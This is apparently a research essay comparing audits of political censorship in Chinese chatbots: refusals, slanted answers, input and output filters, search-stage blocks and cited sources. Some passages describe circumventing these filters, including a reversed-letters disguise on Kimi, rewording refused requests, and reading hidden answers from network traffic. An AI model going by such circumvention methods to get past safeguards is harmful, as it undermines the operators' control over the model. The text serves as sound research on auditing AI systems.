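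Refusals are easy to count with a keyword search. Pan and Xu searched short answers for phrases such as "sorry" and "I cannot", and the results agreed with human and model judgements more than 90% of the time. The same approach fails when a model gives a slanted answer instead of refusing. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models that interpret images as well as text. A keyword search found 73% of the models' refusals but only 4.6% of the answers that promoted the official account, such as one that described a column of tanks in Beijing as a military parade.

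Human readers also find these answers harder to classify. Two people who coded 128 Chinese-language answers for Frank agreed perfectly on which were refusals, but their agreement on evasion was only 0.40, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. AI judges have trouble too. In another of Frank's samples, Gemini classified 43 answers as evasive, and a human coder agreed on only 14. The AI judges that Yang and colleagues used made the opposite mistake, missing more than half of the answers that most human experts thought favoured the official account. A deflection rate from an AI judge is therefore hard to trust unless people have checked a sample of the same answers.

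Omissions are the hardest to detect, because the coder has to know what is missing. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) compares models' answers and flags any that leave out something most of the others mention. For 9% of 310 political figures, GPT-4o left out a crime that 80% of models mentioned. This method wouldn't catch an omission that all the models share.

### Refusals of plain questions

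Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models their questions, generally in 100 separate conversations per model. The tested versions of BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Ernie Bot date from 2023 and DeepSeek's from 2025, and their developers have since replaced them. This table gives results for prompts in Chinese. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that no refusal was also counted as inaccurate.

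| Model | Refused | Completely inaccurate | Inaccurate share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% | 8% | 21% |
| DeepSeek | 36% | 22% | 35% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% | 18% | 26% |
| ChatGLM | 10% | 9% | 10% |
| GPT-4 | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 8% | 8% |

BaiChuan appears as accurate as GPT-4o in the middle column only because it answered so few questions. When it did answer, it was completely wrong about a fifth of the time. Some of these errors could be due to ignorance, since the American models also got 6 to 10% of the questions completely wrong, but ignorance is unlikely to explain all of DeepSeek's. Pan and Xu also measured answer length, which was a weaker sign of censorship. Excluding refusals, DeepSeek's answers were about as long as GPT-4's.

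The Chinese models refused most often on democratic movements, followed by ethnic issues and protests. They rarely refused questions about Chinese leaders, even though platforms have been quick to delete posts about Xi Jinping. This may be because a question such as "Please tell me about Xi Jinping" has an official answer that any developer can safely use, while a post about him could say anything.

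Pan and Xu considered several explanations other than state rules. One is that Chinese models may have learned from text that already lacked sensitive information, in which case they should do worse in Chinese than in English. They did, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The comparison isn't quite exact, because the English questions are sometimes blunter. They use the terms Tiananmen "massacre" and "Great Chinese Famine", where the Chinese questions use "June Fourth incident" and "three years of difficulty". If blunter wording leads to more refusals, the test understates the effect of language.

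Chinese developers might also have less money, weaker technology or customers with different tastes, but any of these should affect harmless questions too. Pan and Xu therefore looked separately at 30 of their questions that they judged less sensitive, after confirming that Baidu's censored search engine returned information on the subjects. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these questions. This is good evidence that political sensitivity explains the gap, though Pan and Xu stress that their study can't show that regulation caused the refusals.

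These results support prediction 1, that companies will differ widely in strictness, but less strongly than the range of 10% to 60% suggests. Without ChatGLM, which predates the 2023 rules, the range is 32% to 60%. Frank's larger test is better evidence because it covers newer models. On 32 pairs of questions in English, the gap between Chinese and Western subjects was 74 points for ERNIE, between 10 and 20 for DeepSeek V3.1, 9 for Kimi K2 and zero for MiniMax.

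### A comparison that failed

Pan and Xu asked chatbots only for information, so their results can't show whether a chatbot treats organising differently from criticism. Liu and colleagues designed their study to test this on ten models, most of them much newer.

They first asked more broadly whether Chinese models are especially strict about politics or strict in general. They compared 58 harmful political requests, on subjects such as rigging elections and staging coups, with 58 non-political requests of similar severity. Four Chinese models refused 89% of the political requests and four American models refused 65%, a gap of 24 points. The Chinese models refused 100% of the non-political requests and the American models refused 94%, a gap of 6 points, so the political gap was 18 points larger.

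With only eight models, that difference could easily be due to chance. There are 70 ways to divide eight models into two groups of four, and 17 of them produce a difference at least this large (p = 0.243). The result also depends heavily on two lenient American models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and disappears without them. The test was unlikely to show much anyway, because the Chinese models already refused every non-political request, and most developers would want a model to refuse to help plan a coup, whatever their government thinks.

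### Organising, opinion and place

The main experiment changes one feature of a request at a time and gives every version to the same model. This method, called a factorial design, avoids comparing models from different countries. The requests cover 18 policy topics, such as the minimum wage, pensions and rules for online speech. For each topic, the user asks for help either to organise a peaceful, lawful action or to research and write something alone. The user either supports or opposes the government's policy. The setting is a pair of Chinese cities, a pair of foreign cities or a pair of invented towns. This gives 2 × 2 × 3 versions of each topic, or 216 requests. For example, the English request about a minimum-wage strike is the same for Guangzhou and Wuhan as for Lyon and Marseille, apart from the names of the cities and the government.

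Where a request was set made the largest difference. The four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set in foreign countries and 28% of those set in invented towns. Kimi gave detailed advice on organising a lawful petition in a Canadian city, but directed the user to official channels for Chinese cities. Chinese platforms made a similar distinction by leaving up posts about collective action abroad.

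The Chinese models also refused requests to organise more often than requests to express an opinion. Across all the settings, they refused 60% of the former and 33% of the latter.

| Request | Supports the government | Opposes the government |
|---|---|---|
| Write an opinion | 24% refused | 42% refused |
| Organise people | 54% refused | 66% refused |

The models refused to help organise support for the government more often than they refused to help write criticism of it, as the collective-action theory predicts. Some of the supportive requests are strange, since few people would strike in favour of a minimum-wage policy, but the experiment also included petitions and public meetings.

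The results only partly match the earlier research. In the 2014 experiment on Chinese websites, whether a post supported or criticised the government had no measurable effect on whether it was censored. Here, opposing the government raised refusals by 15 points, while organising raised them by 27.

Models might also refuse more requests about organising in general, whether or not it is political. To check, Liu and colleagues included 12 non-political requests, half about organising events such as a charity book drive and half about researching them alone. Organising raised refusals by only 8 points in this group, which suggests that politics accounts for most of the effect. But the check used only 12 requests and four models, and in a test that allows for the small number of models, the difference between political and non-political organising could be due to chance (p = 0.26).

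The average also hides large differences between companies.

| Model | Extra refusals for organising, in points | Refused when set in China | Refused when set abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | +49 | 99% | 61% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | +42 | 71% | 13% |
| Kimi K2.6 | +19 | 85% | 11% |
| DeepSeek | −2 | 90% | 11% |

The prediction that chatbots will refuse requests for help with organising more often than requests for criticism (prediction 2) therefore holds for three of the four companies. The exception is DeepSeek. It refused so many requests about China that its refusal rate there had little room to rise for organising, but it showed no sign of the pattern overall either. Companies also agreed more closely on requests about China than on requests about other countries, which qualifies prediction 1. They may agree that China is the main subject to restrict but differ in how much they restrict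 requests about other countries.

American models showed the same pattern more weakly. They refused 23% of requests set in China and none set in foreign countries, and 15% of requests to organise compared with 0.5% of requests for an opinion. No Chinese regulator requires these refusals. They may be meant to protect the user, since organising a strike in China can be dangerous even for someone who describes it as lawful. They may also reflect a broader tendency to avoid offending authoritarian governments. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports on a study in which major models were likely to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders around the world. Some of the Chinese models' refusals may have the same cause, so not all of the 86% can be counted as evidence of state control.

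### Refusals beyond organising

The Chinese models refused 42% of requests to help write criticism, even though these involved nobody but the user. Models that followed the collective-action theory closely would have helped. To find out whether the models had mistaken criticism for organising, Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests instead of carrying them out. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly labelled 95% of the requests for criticism as not involving organising. Doubao refused to classify most of the requests about political organising in China.

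At least three of the models can distinguish requests that involve organising from those that don't, but they still refuse some that don't. DeepSeek refused 35% of the requests it had itself labelled as not involving organising, Qwen 18% and Kimi 8%. These figures are provisional because the models classified the requests in Chinese and refused them in English.

The wording may explain some of the refusals. In the strike topics, the opinion version is a request for help with a "strike brief", so it contains the word "strike" even though nobody is organising one. A model might refuse because of that word alone, and could still classify the request correctly when asked to reason about it.

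Prediction 3 is that liability will make companies block more than the state's own priorities require. The refusals of criticism fit this prediction if the state still tolerates criticism, as it seemed to in 2013. If its priorities have changed, the companies may be blocking exactly what it wants blocked. Doubao's refusals of 61% of the requests set abroad are clearer evidence of excess, because the Chinese state has no obvious reason to prevent, for example, a campaign about pensions in Paris.

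Pan and Xu's less sensitive questions are closer to the test proposed in prediction 3, because they cover subjects people can read about openly in China. The Chinese models refused these much less often than the full list, which counts somewhat against the prediction. Over-blocking therefore seems to affect requests for help with political activity more than requests for publicly available facts.

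Even where companies do block too much, liability may not be the reason. Liu and colleagues suggest that safety training on other kinds of harm may have carried over to politics, or that the training data may have made the models more likely to refuse. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also can't show whether a refusal came from the model or from the company's own filter, because they counted both as refusals.

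### More deflection in Chinese

When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, organising raised refusals by about 29 points, almost the same as in English. The difference in refusals between requests set in China and those set abroad was 18 points, compared with 62 in English. It was smaller partly because the models more often gave heavily qualified answers that provided only some of the help requested. These answers, which Liu and colleagues call deflections, made up 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. Counting them as failures to help raises the difference in Chinese to 32 points.

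Even this probably understates deflection. Liu and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it sent the user to official channels without helping, or answered a different, safer question, although many users wouldn't recognise either as a refusal. Two AI reviewers classified the answers, and their labels closely matched those of people who checked a sample of 480.

Refusals are also a poor guide to what a persistent user can obtain, since the model often answered a reworded request after refusing the original.

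Newer models may be replacing refusals with the official account. Yang and colleagues compared four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models that interpret images. Refusals fell from 9% to about 5%, while answers that favoured the official account rose from 5% to 33%. Frank found a similar pattern in Qwen's text models using 16 questions in Chinese. Qwen2.5 refused one question and Qwen3 refused four. The two Qwen3.5 models refused none but received the highest possible score for promoting the Party's position. Sixteen questions are very few, as Frank's own experience with small tests shows. Yang and colleagues point out that the models they compared also differ in size and design.

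The German company Aleph Alpha found a similar mixture of refusals and official statements in a test it published in September 2026. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), the test covered 967 sensitive subjects, and models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers in only 17% to 41% of cases and otherwise repeated official doctrine, deflected or refused. Aleph Alpha develops competing models, so it has an interest in the result.

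China's technical standard may have encouraged this change by limiting refusals. But the 2024 version already included that limit, and Qwen3, released in 2025, refused more of Frank's questions than Qwen2.5 had. If the standard is responsible, its effect wasn't steady.

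## Testing for filters on prompts and answers

A chatbot's refusal may come from the model or from a filter, and studies that count refusals usually include both. A tester can often tell them apart by watching how the answer arrives. A model writes its refusal piece by piece, like any other answer, while a filter interrupts the exchange, which can leave traces on the screen or in the data the server sends to the browser.

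### What a filter leaves behind

The clearest sign of a filter on answers is text that appears and then vanishes. Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes asking DeepSeek in 2025 for a list of Chinese Nobel laureates. Several scientists' names appeared, but the whole text vanished as DeepSeek began to write "Liu", the surname of the dissident Liu Xiaobo. A model can't delete text it has already sent, so something outside the model must have removed it.

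DeepSeek still removes some answers after it starts displaying them. AIthropology Lab's *The answers that disappear* (2026) describes a test on the night of 17 November 2026, in which the group asked DeepSeek in Spanish whether Weibo and other platforms delete feminist posts. The screen showed that DeepSeek had found 29 search results and opened five pages, and its displayed reasoning included the point that the CAC's clean-up campaigns target "extreme feminism". All of this then disappeared and was replaced by a one-line message that the question was beyond DeepSeek's current scope. DeepSeek used almost the same sentence in March 2025. The group has a record of the missing text only because it saved the page a few seconds after asking.

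The regulator had publicly announced one of these campaigns in January 2025, so DeepSeek seems to have hidden something the state had published. This supports prediction 3, that companies will block more than the state's priorities require, but only slightly, because it comes from one question on one night.

The data a service returns to developers is often more explicit than what users see on the screen. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API*, a manual for software developers, lists separate codes for why an answer ended, including a normal stop, a content filter and a shortage of computing power. The last two might look alike on the screen. Alibaba also screens every prompt and answer that passes through its service for developers. Qwen Cloud's *Content moderation, input/output guardrails, and responsible AI practices across all modalities* lists separate messages for blocked inputs and blocked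 outputs. Alibaba Cloud's *error code* page attributes these blocks to a system called Green Net (绿网).

Ablove and colleagues worked out the signals for five chatbots:

| Service | What the user sees | What the browser receives |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | A content security warning | A "data inspection failed" error that names the stage, input or output |
| DeepSeek | A sentence that looks like an ordinary reply | A "content filter" code |
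| Kimi | An apology | A "content filter" code |
| Doubao | An apology, and a pop-up that suggests a new subject | No error, but an internal risk number |
| Baidu-Chat | A suggestion to change the subject, or a fragment of an answer | No error, but sometimes a safety flag |

### Five chatbots and 240 questions

Ablove and colleagues looked for these signals by recording both what the screen displayed and what the browser received. With three experts on Chinese information controls, they compiled 80 potentially sensitive questions, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. They put all 240 versions to each chatbot five times from 9 to 16 March 2025. A program typed each question into the service's website at a human pace and opened a new chat every time, so that earlier questions couldn't affect the answer. The researchers decrypted the traffic between browser and server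 so that, if the server had sent text that the screen didn't show, they could look for the signal that made it disappear.

This table counts a question if the service blocked it at any stage in at least one of five runs. The last column gives the share of all 1,200 runs that ended in a block. For Qwen and Doubao, this share is an estimate from other figures in the study.

| Service | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese | Total of 240 | Runs blocked |
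|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 | 186 | 42% |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 | 117 | 32% |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | 88 | 19% |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 | 62 | about 19% |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 | about 5% |

Baidu-Chat blocked 13 times as many questions as Doubao, which strongly supports prediction 1, that companies will differ widely in strictness. The ranking depends partly on whether one counts questions or runs. DeepSeek blocked many more questions than Qwen but about the same share of runs, because Qwen blocked its fewer questions more consistently. Some of the blocks by Baidu-Chat, Kimi and DeepSeek came during or just after the search for documents, rather than on the prompt or the answer.

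A chatbot with few filter blocks can still refuse many requests. Doubao had the fewest blocks here, yet it refused 99% of the requests set in China in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. They tested a newer version with different requests, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But ByteDance may rely more on training than on filters, in which case counting only filter blocks would make Doubao look far more open than it is.

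All 80 questions were potentially sensitive, so the study also can't show how often the filters stop harmless ones.

### What repetition can show

Repeating a question helps distinguish an input filter from an output filter, even if the tester can't read the traffic. The prompt stays the same but the answer varies, so an output filter should block some answers and not others.

An output filter that blocks the answer to a question with probability 0.6 on each run will block all five answers in five runs with probability 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Five blocks in a row are therefore a good reason to suspect a rule on the prompt, but they don't prove it, because the output filter may block nearly every answer to that question.

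| Chance of a block on each run | Chance of five blocks in five runs | Runs needed to bring the chance of an unbroken row below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8% | 6 |
| 80% | 33% | 14 |
| 90% | 59% | 29 |
| 95% | 77% | 59 |
| 99% | 95% | 299 |

Across repeated runs of the same prompt, one complete answer is more informative than several blocks, because a fixed rule on the prompt would have blocked every run unless the company changed the rule between runs.

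Input filters behaved as this reasoning predicts. Qwen's filter stopped 33 prompts and did so 165 times, which is all five runs for every prompt. If each block had been only 90% likely, a perfect record would have had a chance of about one in 35 million. The input filters of DeepSeek, Kimi and Doubao were just as consistent. (Baidu-Chat blocked a prompt before starting its search steps only once.)

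Output filters were much less regular. They removed the answers to 349 questions at least once, with each service and language counted separately, but did so in all five runs for only 29. On average they acted in about 2.3 of the five runs. If all 349 questions had been equally likely to lose their answers, only about six would have lost them every time. Some questions must therefore lead to forbidden text far more reliably than others. For example, DeepSeek's output filter removed the answer to "Who is the leader of China?" in at least four of five runs in each language.

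Repeating a question can't show whether an output filter or a trained refusal prevented the answer, because both vary from run to run. Questions that drew a trained refusal from a model did so in only about 60% of runs on average.

The input filters seem to react more to words than to meaning. Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao each blocked the same questions in simplified and traditional Chinese, but a largely different set in English. A filter based on meaning should have treated a translation like the original. Every prompt that an input filter blocked contained a word or combination of words that triggered the filter on its own, much as on WeChat. Four of the five services blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" in both Chinese scripts, along with a question about "May 35th", code for 4 June.

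These results support prediction 4's claim that blocks are identical on every run, but only for input filters. One week of testing can't show whether companies also add new blocks within hours of an event, as the prediction expects, but continuous monitoring could. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes *AI Watchman*, a system that repeatedly tests DeepSeek's chatbot and OpenAI's models. It tests OpenAI's moderation check separately from the models, so researchers can tell which of the two has changed.

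### A filter that changed its mind

Potash (2026), in *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts*, came across a less consistent input filter while giving models up to 1,024 randomly chosen Wikipedia paragraphs for a guessing game. Moonshot's service for Kimi K3 rejected the larger sets as "high risk", and Z.ai's service for GLM-5.3 rejected every set of 1,024.

Potash sent Kimi one of the rejected prompts ten times in a row, and the filter blocked it every time, although the same prompt had passed twice before. The filter also let through one complete game with 1,024 paragraphs but stopped the other seven games of that size. Each such game sends the full set of paragraphs 11 times, so the passes seem to have come in clusters. The cause could be something that changes slowly, such as the filter's settings or the server that handles the request. If so, ten quick repeats may all run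 under the same conditions, and a tester would learn more by spreading them over several days.

To find what had triggered the filters, Potash repeatedly halved the set of paragraphs and sent each half again. One block was enough to count a half as blocked, but it had to pass three times in a row to count as passing. Three paragraphs had triggered Kimi's filter. They described a class of Taiwanese frigates, the purged intellectual Luo Longji, and Simon Cheng, a Hong Kong activist whom Chinese authorities detained in 2019. The paragraph about Cheng also triggered Z.ai's filter. The search on Z.ai stopped there, so the other two may trigger it as well.

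Three paragraphs in 1,024 is 0.3%, which suggests that Kimi's filter lets almost all ordinary English text through. But longer prompts are more likely to trigger it. At that rate, a prompt with ten random Wikipedia paragraphs has about a 3% chance of containing a forbidden one, and a prompt with 512 has about a 78% chance. A business that gives Kimi long collections of documents could therefore trigger the filter without asking about politics.

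### Answers that users received but couldn't see

In the study by Ablove and colleagues, output filters acted only after the user's computer had received part or all of the answer. In one run, Qwen's server answered "Who is the leader of China?" with a full reply naming Xi, but the screen showed a connection error and a warning that the output might contain inappropriate content.

The answers that DeepSeek and Qwen removed were on average nearly as long as their complete answers. Kimi usually stopped earlier. Baidu-Chat sent the whole answer but displayed only part of it, sometimes just a word or two. In one example from the slides by Ablove and colleagues, a user who asked about the Cultural Revolution saw one sentence about China's move from traditional to modern culture. The hidden text described how Mao used the movement to make himself the country's absolute ruler.

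These hidden answers are unusually good evidence of where the control is applied. If the server sends a correct answer and the interface then hides it, neither ignorance nor post-training stopped the model from answering in that run.

Ablove and colleagues warn that the leaks may not last. If a company held back the model's text until the filter had checked it, an outside tester would see only a pause and then a message, and would have to repeat the test to guess whether the filter had checked the prompt or the answer.

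### False alarms and missed filters

Fixed wording is a weaker sign of a filter than it seems. The trained refusals that Ablove and colleagues recorded also repeated set sentences word for word, and DeepSeek produced one of these sentences 36 times. DeepSeek's input blocks look much like these refusals on screen, so the researchers needed network traffic data to tell them apart. Reporters Without Borders thought the chatbots' nearly identical replies on human rights seemed to come from an official database. But stored replies should match exactly, and a trained model would explain near-copies at least as well.

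A tester who takes Qwen's reported connection problem literally will discard a real block, while one who treats every failure as censorship will count technical faults as blocks. In the Taiwan study *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Qwen3 Max returned status code 400 for several questions, including "When is Taiwan's National Day?" The study attributes this to a filter on the server. That is probably right, but code 400 only means that the server rejected the request, and Alibaba also uses it for problems such as oversized files. The more specific error message would have identified the cause. The study also reached Qwen through OpenRouter, an intermediary that may add its own filter.

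A confirmed filter may not be political. Alibaba Cloud's instructions for its filtering service show a request for a plan to rob a bank returning the "data inspection failed" error. American companies use similar filters. Microsoft's *Content filtering* describes separate programs that run alongside OpenAI's models and check for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Evidence of state control therefore has to come from which subjects a filter blocks.

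It can also be hard to tell which subject triggered a filter. The paragraph about Simon Cheng mentioned the charge of soliciting prostitutes, which he denies. When Potash deleted the sentence containing the charge, Z.ai accepted the paragraph. But that sentence also described Cheng's detention, so either the sexual term or the politics could have triggered the filter. The other two paragraphs that Kimi rejected contained no sexual terms, so politics is the more likely explanation there.

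Filters that leave no message are harder to detect. Baidu-Chat's cut-off answers could have been mistaken for the effect of a slow browser, and the researchers ruled that out only because answers to the same questions kept stopping early. Qwen Cloud advises developers to respond gracefully instead of showing users its raw error messages. An app that follows this advice may replace a clear trace of filtering with a bland apology, and its users won't be able to tell that a filter acted. Published counts of filter blocks are therefore best read as minimums.

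Ablove and colleagues eventually got a relevant answer to every question that an input or output filter had blocked, which supports the part of prediction 6 about determined users.

### Differences between countries

Ablove and colleagues accessed the chatbots mainly from the United States, but from 19 to 24 February 2025 they also tested them on public Wi-Fi in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. The websites and their error signals worked the same way in all three places. If DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a prompt at the input stage in one place, it also blocked it in the others. Kimi and Baidu-Chat connected to the same servers everywhere.

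This counts against one version of prediction 7, that users inside and outside China will meet different controls. WeChat largely exempted accounts with foreign numbers from its keyword filter, but chatbot companies didn't do the same for foreign visitors. Baidu-Chat blocked more than three-quarters of the questions for users in the United States. The filters aren't confined to the public websites either, since Potash encountered them in 2026 through Moonshot's and Z.ai's services for developers.

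The study by Ablove and colleagues had no test location in mainland China, so it is still unknown whether users there face stricter filters. A fair comparison would put the same questions to mainland and foreign accounts at the same time, because the services change quickly. During the study, Baidu-Chat began to offer DeepSeek's models and Kimi began to accept Google logins. A difference between a foreign account tested before such a change and a mainland account tested after it could come from the update.

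## Testing for control through search

A chatbot that draws on censored search results can give a censored answer even if its own filters block nothing. Search engines in China have restricted their results for years, so they are the closest precedent. Citizen Lab's *Missing Links* (2023) measured these restrictions on eight platforms accessible in China, including Weibo, the video site Bilibili and the search engines Baidu, Sogou and Microsoft's Bing.

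### How Citizen Lab found the search rules

An empty search result can be ambiguous, as it was on Weibo in 2014. Citizen Lab's researchers avoided this by writing searches that should always find something. On Bing, for example, they searched for pages containing either "microsoft" or Xi Jinping's name. Plenty of pages mention Microsoft, so an empty result meant that Xi's name had triggered a censorship rule. If a longer text triggered a rule, a program kept cutting it until it had isolated the words responsible. The program then repeated the test twice over three hours in case the first result was an error.

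In February 2023 Citizen Lab tested 505,903 keywords from censorship lists found on other platforms in earlier work. It discovered 60,774 keyword combinations that triggered censorship. Some rules made a platform return no results, which Citizen Lab calls hard censorship. Others allowed results only from approved sources, which it calls soft censorship. To detect soft censorship, the researchers limited the search to microsoft.com, a popular site that was unlikely to be on a list of approved political sources. If that search returned nothing but the same search without the site limit returned results, the platform was showing only approved sites.

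In a separate test with the names of 18,863 notable people, the three web search engines relied almost entirely on soft censorship. Baidu and Sogou withheld all results for the same two people, Xi's daughter and a martial artist with dissenting political views. Bing never withheld all results for a name.

| Search engine | Names with hard or soft censorship | Approved sites found |
|---|---|---|
| Sogou | 282 | 13 to 67, depending on the name |
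| Baidu | 219 | About 70 or 301, depending on the name |
| Bing | 189 | 92 |

Most of the approved sites were state-approved news outlets, and many of the rest belonged to the government or the Party. The real lists may be longer, because the researchers checked only 326 sites.

Soft censorship has much the same effect as flooding, but nobody has to publish anything extra, because the search engine removes pages that compete with state media. It also suits the company, since a user who gets no results may try another search engine. It would be even harder to notice in a chatbot, where the user sees one answer instead of ten links to state media.

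The number of rules is a poor measure of how much a search engine censors. Baidu had 559 soft-censorship rules containing the character for Xi Jinping's surname. Bing had one, but it covered every search containing that character, including searches for an actress called Xi Xue. Search rules also change in response to the news. By 2 April 2023, about two weeks after the International Criminal Court issued a warrant for Putin, Baidu was withholding all results for searches that combined "arrest warrant", "Putin" and "Xi Jinping". A chatbot that used Baidu's search engine could be subject to such a rule.

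Whether a chatbot inherits a search engine's keyword rule depends on the words it sends to that engine. Ablove and colleagues found that Baidu-Chat searched for the user's exact question, while DeepSeek, Kimi and Doubao wrote their own variations. Rewriting a question could remove or add words that trigger the rule.

### Blocks before and after the results arrive

A company can limit a chatbot's sources or end the exchange after a search. It can also stop the chatbot from searching at all, so that the model has to rely on its training.

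Ablove and colleagues found clear evidence that some services end the exchange after a search. Kimi blocked 121 runs across 30 questions after the search results had arrived, and Baidu-Chat blocked 69 across 28. DeepSeek did this only occasionally. Baidu-Chat also stopped 38 runs after announcing what it would search for but before sending any results.

When a service blocked an exchange after the search, the user's browser had already received the links, although the screen didn't show them. Kimi returned an average of 27 links per question, Baidu-Chat 24 and DeepSeek 18. These links are the best record a tester has of what the service found before it blocked the answer.

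A search can also undo a user's attempt to disguise a question. The researchers asked Kimi about "knat nam" and told it to reverse the letters in each word. Kimi decoded this as "Tank Man", the protester who stood in front of a column of tanks in 1989, searched for him and then blocked the exchange. Switching search off avoided these blocks, but that helps only if the model can answer without searching.

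### Why DeepSeek's figures don't settle the cause

Each service could respond with or without searching. This table excludes prompts that an input filter blocked. A trained refusal counts as unblocked, because no filter acted on it.

| Service | Runs with a completed search | Unblocked after a completed search | Unblocked without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 98% | 95% | 80% |
| Baidu-Chat | 89% | 65% | 2% |
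| Kimi | 81% | 67% | 91% |
| Doubao | 60% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| DeepSeek | 15% | 22% | 88% |

DeepSeek answered 22% of the time after a completed search and 88% of the time when it skipped the search. This gap doesn't show that searching caused the blocks, because DeepSeek chose when to search and may have searched mostly for questions that were likely to end in a block anyway. If it searches mainly when a question concerns current politics, and its output filter removes most answers about current politics with or without a search, the same gap would appear even if searching had no effect.

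Only 4% of DeepSeek's completed searches ended in a block at the search stage. In another 74%, the output filter removed the answer. Searching may have contributed to these removals, for example by giving the model forbidden names to repeat, but these figures can't separate that effect from the effect of the questions chosen.

The published DeepSeek figures are also inconsistent. Together, the percentages imply that the output filter removed roughly 230 answers, but the study's count is 143. The figures for the other four services are consistent. If the error is in the share of runs that searched, the gap between the two answer rates is real but is based on fewer searches than the published share implies. If the error is in one of the answer rates, the gap could be much smaller or somewhat larger.

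Baidu-Chat's 2% needs a different explanation, since it comes from runs that began a search but didn't finish it, in many cases because Baidu-Chat had blocked them. It is therefore little evidence of how Baidu-Chat answers when it doesn't search at all.

### A fairer test

To measure the effect of searching, the tester has to control when the chatbot may search. The tester asks the same model each question many times, with search switched on for a random half of the runs and off for the rest. The tester should then compare all the runs with search on to all the runs with search off, even if the chatbot didn't always search when it could. Otherwise, the chatbot's choices about when to search would recreate the DeepSeek problem.

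The tester also needs to save the search terms, every link the browser receives and every source the answer cites, before a filter can remove them. The web changes quickly, so all the runs should be close together in time. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) put 11,200 questions to each of ten models from American companies within the same 15 days, then tried to download every page the models cited. Forums often blocked the downloads, so such a record can underrepresent what ordinary people write.

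Finally, the tester runs the same search terms through an uncensored search engine. Citizen Lab used Bing from Canada as its reference because it knew of no Chinese political censorship of Bing's results there. But its earlier research had found such censorship in Bing's search suggestions in North America, so a second engine would be a sensible check. Search engines return different links even for harmless questions, so the tester also needs to ask some of these to measure how much the chatbot's sources normally differ from the reference.

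| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The chatbot searches for harmless news but not for sensitive news of the same age | A rule or training that discourages searching |
| It answers with search off, but a filter blocks it with search on | A block at the search stage, or an output filter reacting to what the search found |
| It answers both ways, but cites only official sources on sensitive subjects when the reference finds others | Restricted sources, or a search engine that was already censored |
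| It withholds the answer both ways | Probably an input filter or the model's training |

If the sources seem restricted, the tester can paste in articles from the reference search and ask the question again. A fuller answer would suggest that missing documents had limited the first one. The test works best on a downloaded copy of the model, because a service's input filter may reject the articles.

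### Which sources Chinese chatbots use

In tests by Ablove and colleagues, Baidu-Chat returned a baidu.com link 45% of the time, and 22% of Doubao's search results came from Toutiao, a news platform that Doubao's owner, ByteDance, also owns. Companies have a commercial reason to send users to their own sites, but whatever the motive, a chatbot that depends on those sites also inherits their censorship.

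The services didn't limit foreign users to approved sites. Their most common sources came from 33 websites, seven of which China blocks, including Wikipedia and the *New York Times*. The study breaks down some of the commonly retrieved foreign sites by service and lists none of them under Baidu-Chat. Finding a blocked site didn't usually stop the exchange. When Kimi's results included Wikipedia, 41% of runs ended in a block, compared with 33% of all its completed searches. The subjects of the questions may explain the difference. Users in mainland China may get a narrower set of sources.

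In a much larger audit of more recent versions, *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?*, Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 160,860 citations from Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen and Tencent's Yuanbao. News media supplied 29% of the citations and government bodies less than 5%. One website supplied 29% of the citations in Doubao's phone app, which relied heavily on Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese version of TikTok. DeepSeek's most-cited site supplied only about 5%.

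The researchers work for a company that monitors AI search for brands, and their 614 questions were mostly about topics such as restaurants, appliances and medical care, so the audit can't show what these chatbots cite on Tibet or Tiananmen. Testers also have to specify which version of a service they used, because Qwen's app and website cited almost none of the same pages for the same questions. Even at the level of whole websites, their sources overlapped by only 19%.

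### State media in other chatbots' answers

Audits with political questions have mostly tested Western chatbots, whose developers have no duty to promote Beijing's account. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), by the Washington think tank FDD, reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini cited state-aligned media in 57% of their answers to about 180 questions on Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan. That figure is a poor guide to Chinese influence because FDD counts Al Jazeera as state-aligned, and it was by far the most cited of these outlets. *China Daily*, which belongs to the Communist Party's propaganda department, appeared in answers to 20% of the questions about Taiwan, and to the same share of those worded in Taiwan's favour.

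The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports a larger test in which four chatbots cited state-controlled outlets, such as China's *Global Times* and Russia's RT, in 35% of answers about foreign policy.

FDD attributes this to the same imbalance that affects training data: state media are free to read, and many independent newspapers aren't. It cites a study by the public relations firm BuzzStream in which 71% of major news sites blocked AI systems from retrieving their articles. State media could then fill the gap without any government interfering with the chatbot. This explanation is plausible, but FDD didn't check whether chatbots cite state media less when independent coverage is freely available.

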